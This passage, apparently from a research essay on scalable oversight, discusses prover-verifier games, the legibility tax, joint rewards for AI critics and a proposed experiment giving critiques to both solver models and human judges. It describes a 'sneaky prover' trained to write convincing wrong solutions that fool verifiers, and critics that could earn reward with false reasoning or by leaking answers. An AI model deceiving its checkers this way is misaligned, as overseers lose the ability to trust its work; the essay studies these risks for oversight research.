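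The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the next verifier can learn to resist tricks that exploit them. A helpful prover then has to convince a verifier that is hard to fool.

Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This supports the idea that text written for a model can also become clearer to people. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, though Kirchner and colleagues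 warn that this part was a pilot study with design flaws.

A usefulness reward resembles the first experiment more than the second, since it depends on results and not on whether anyone can follow the text. The critiques quoted in these papers are still readable English, but that may be because the training was fairly short, so it's weak evidence that critiques would stay readable with longer training.

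The verifier's size also mattered. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. In CTRL, the solver was the same size as the critic, so training with a weaker solver might produce critiques that people find easier to follow. However, a verifier has to judge whether a solution is correct, as an overseer does, while a solver can benefit from advice without judging whether it's true.

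Kim and Lee avoid most of the legibility tax by training one Llama-2-7B model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions, without changing the answers, so that a small verifier can check them. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A similar model could rewrite a critic's advice for an overseer, but it couldn't supply a diagnosis that the advice lacked.

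### One diagnosis for two readers

The best reply to these doubts is that a correct, specific diagnosis should help anyone. From "Sorting keeps duplicates, so try [5, 5, 3]", the solver learns what to fix, and a person gets something to check in a few seconds, even if they couldn't have found the error alone. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives an extreme case among models. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of a set of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of the verdicts GPT-3.5 Turbo gave when critiquing answers. That figure depends on how many of the answers were wrong, and people may differ from models, but checking often seems easier than solving.

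Joint rewards strengthen this reply. With a usefulness reward alone, a critic can succeed by vaguely encouraging the model to try again. Critique-RL and RefCritic make that harder by also rewarding the critic for judging the attempt correctly. RefCritic also got better at locating the first wrong step, which an overseer needs to know. The 2022 summary experiment supports the same reply, because the critiques selected for how helpful the model predicted people would find them also led to better revisions.

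*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) argues that human annotators have to write accurate, complete and constructive critiques because those critiques must guide a model to a correct video caption. This seems plausible for people trying to explain what they see, but a critic trained by reinforcement learning could leak the answer instead.

I expect joint training to make a critic's feedback more informative to people on average, but neither reward depends on whether the explanation is true. A critique can receive the full reward with a correct verdict, a false reason and a suggestion that happens to work. Both rewards also require an answer key or a trusted judge, which overseers often lack on the tasks where they most need help. The critic would have to learn on tasks with known answers and still give honest, clear feedback on tasks without them.

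### Giving the same critiques to both readers

An experiment could measure the link between helping a model and informing people by giving each critique to both a solver model and human judges, then comparing the gains. The solver would revise the attempt. The judges would see the attempt and the critique, but not the revision, and would decide whether the attempt is right and point to the error if it isn't.

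| Critique | Solver fixes the function, out of 10 tries | People find an input that breaks it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Bare verdict | 3 | 4 |
| Diagnosis | 8 | 9 |
| Replacement program | 10 | 5 |

Rewarding critiques for helping the solver would favor the replacement program, but the diagnosis is the best critique for an overseer. If real critiques showed the same pattern, the solver's success would be a poor substitute for testing critiques on people. Researchers could rely on that easier measure with more confidence if the critiques that helped the solver most usually helped people most too.

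About half of the attempts should be right, to show how often a critique leads people to abandon a correct judgment. Some of the wrong attempts should have flaws that no revision can fix. The tasks need to be hard enough that people struggle within the time limit, but experts must have established the answers beforehand.

Six conditions would cover the main comparisons: no critique, a generic critique, an untrained critic, a critic trained for correct verdicts, one trained for usefulness, and one trained for both. Detecting a rise in people's accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 independent judgments per condition, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. At five minutes per judgment, the six conditions would take about 175 hours.
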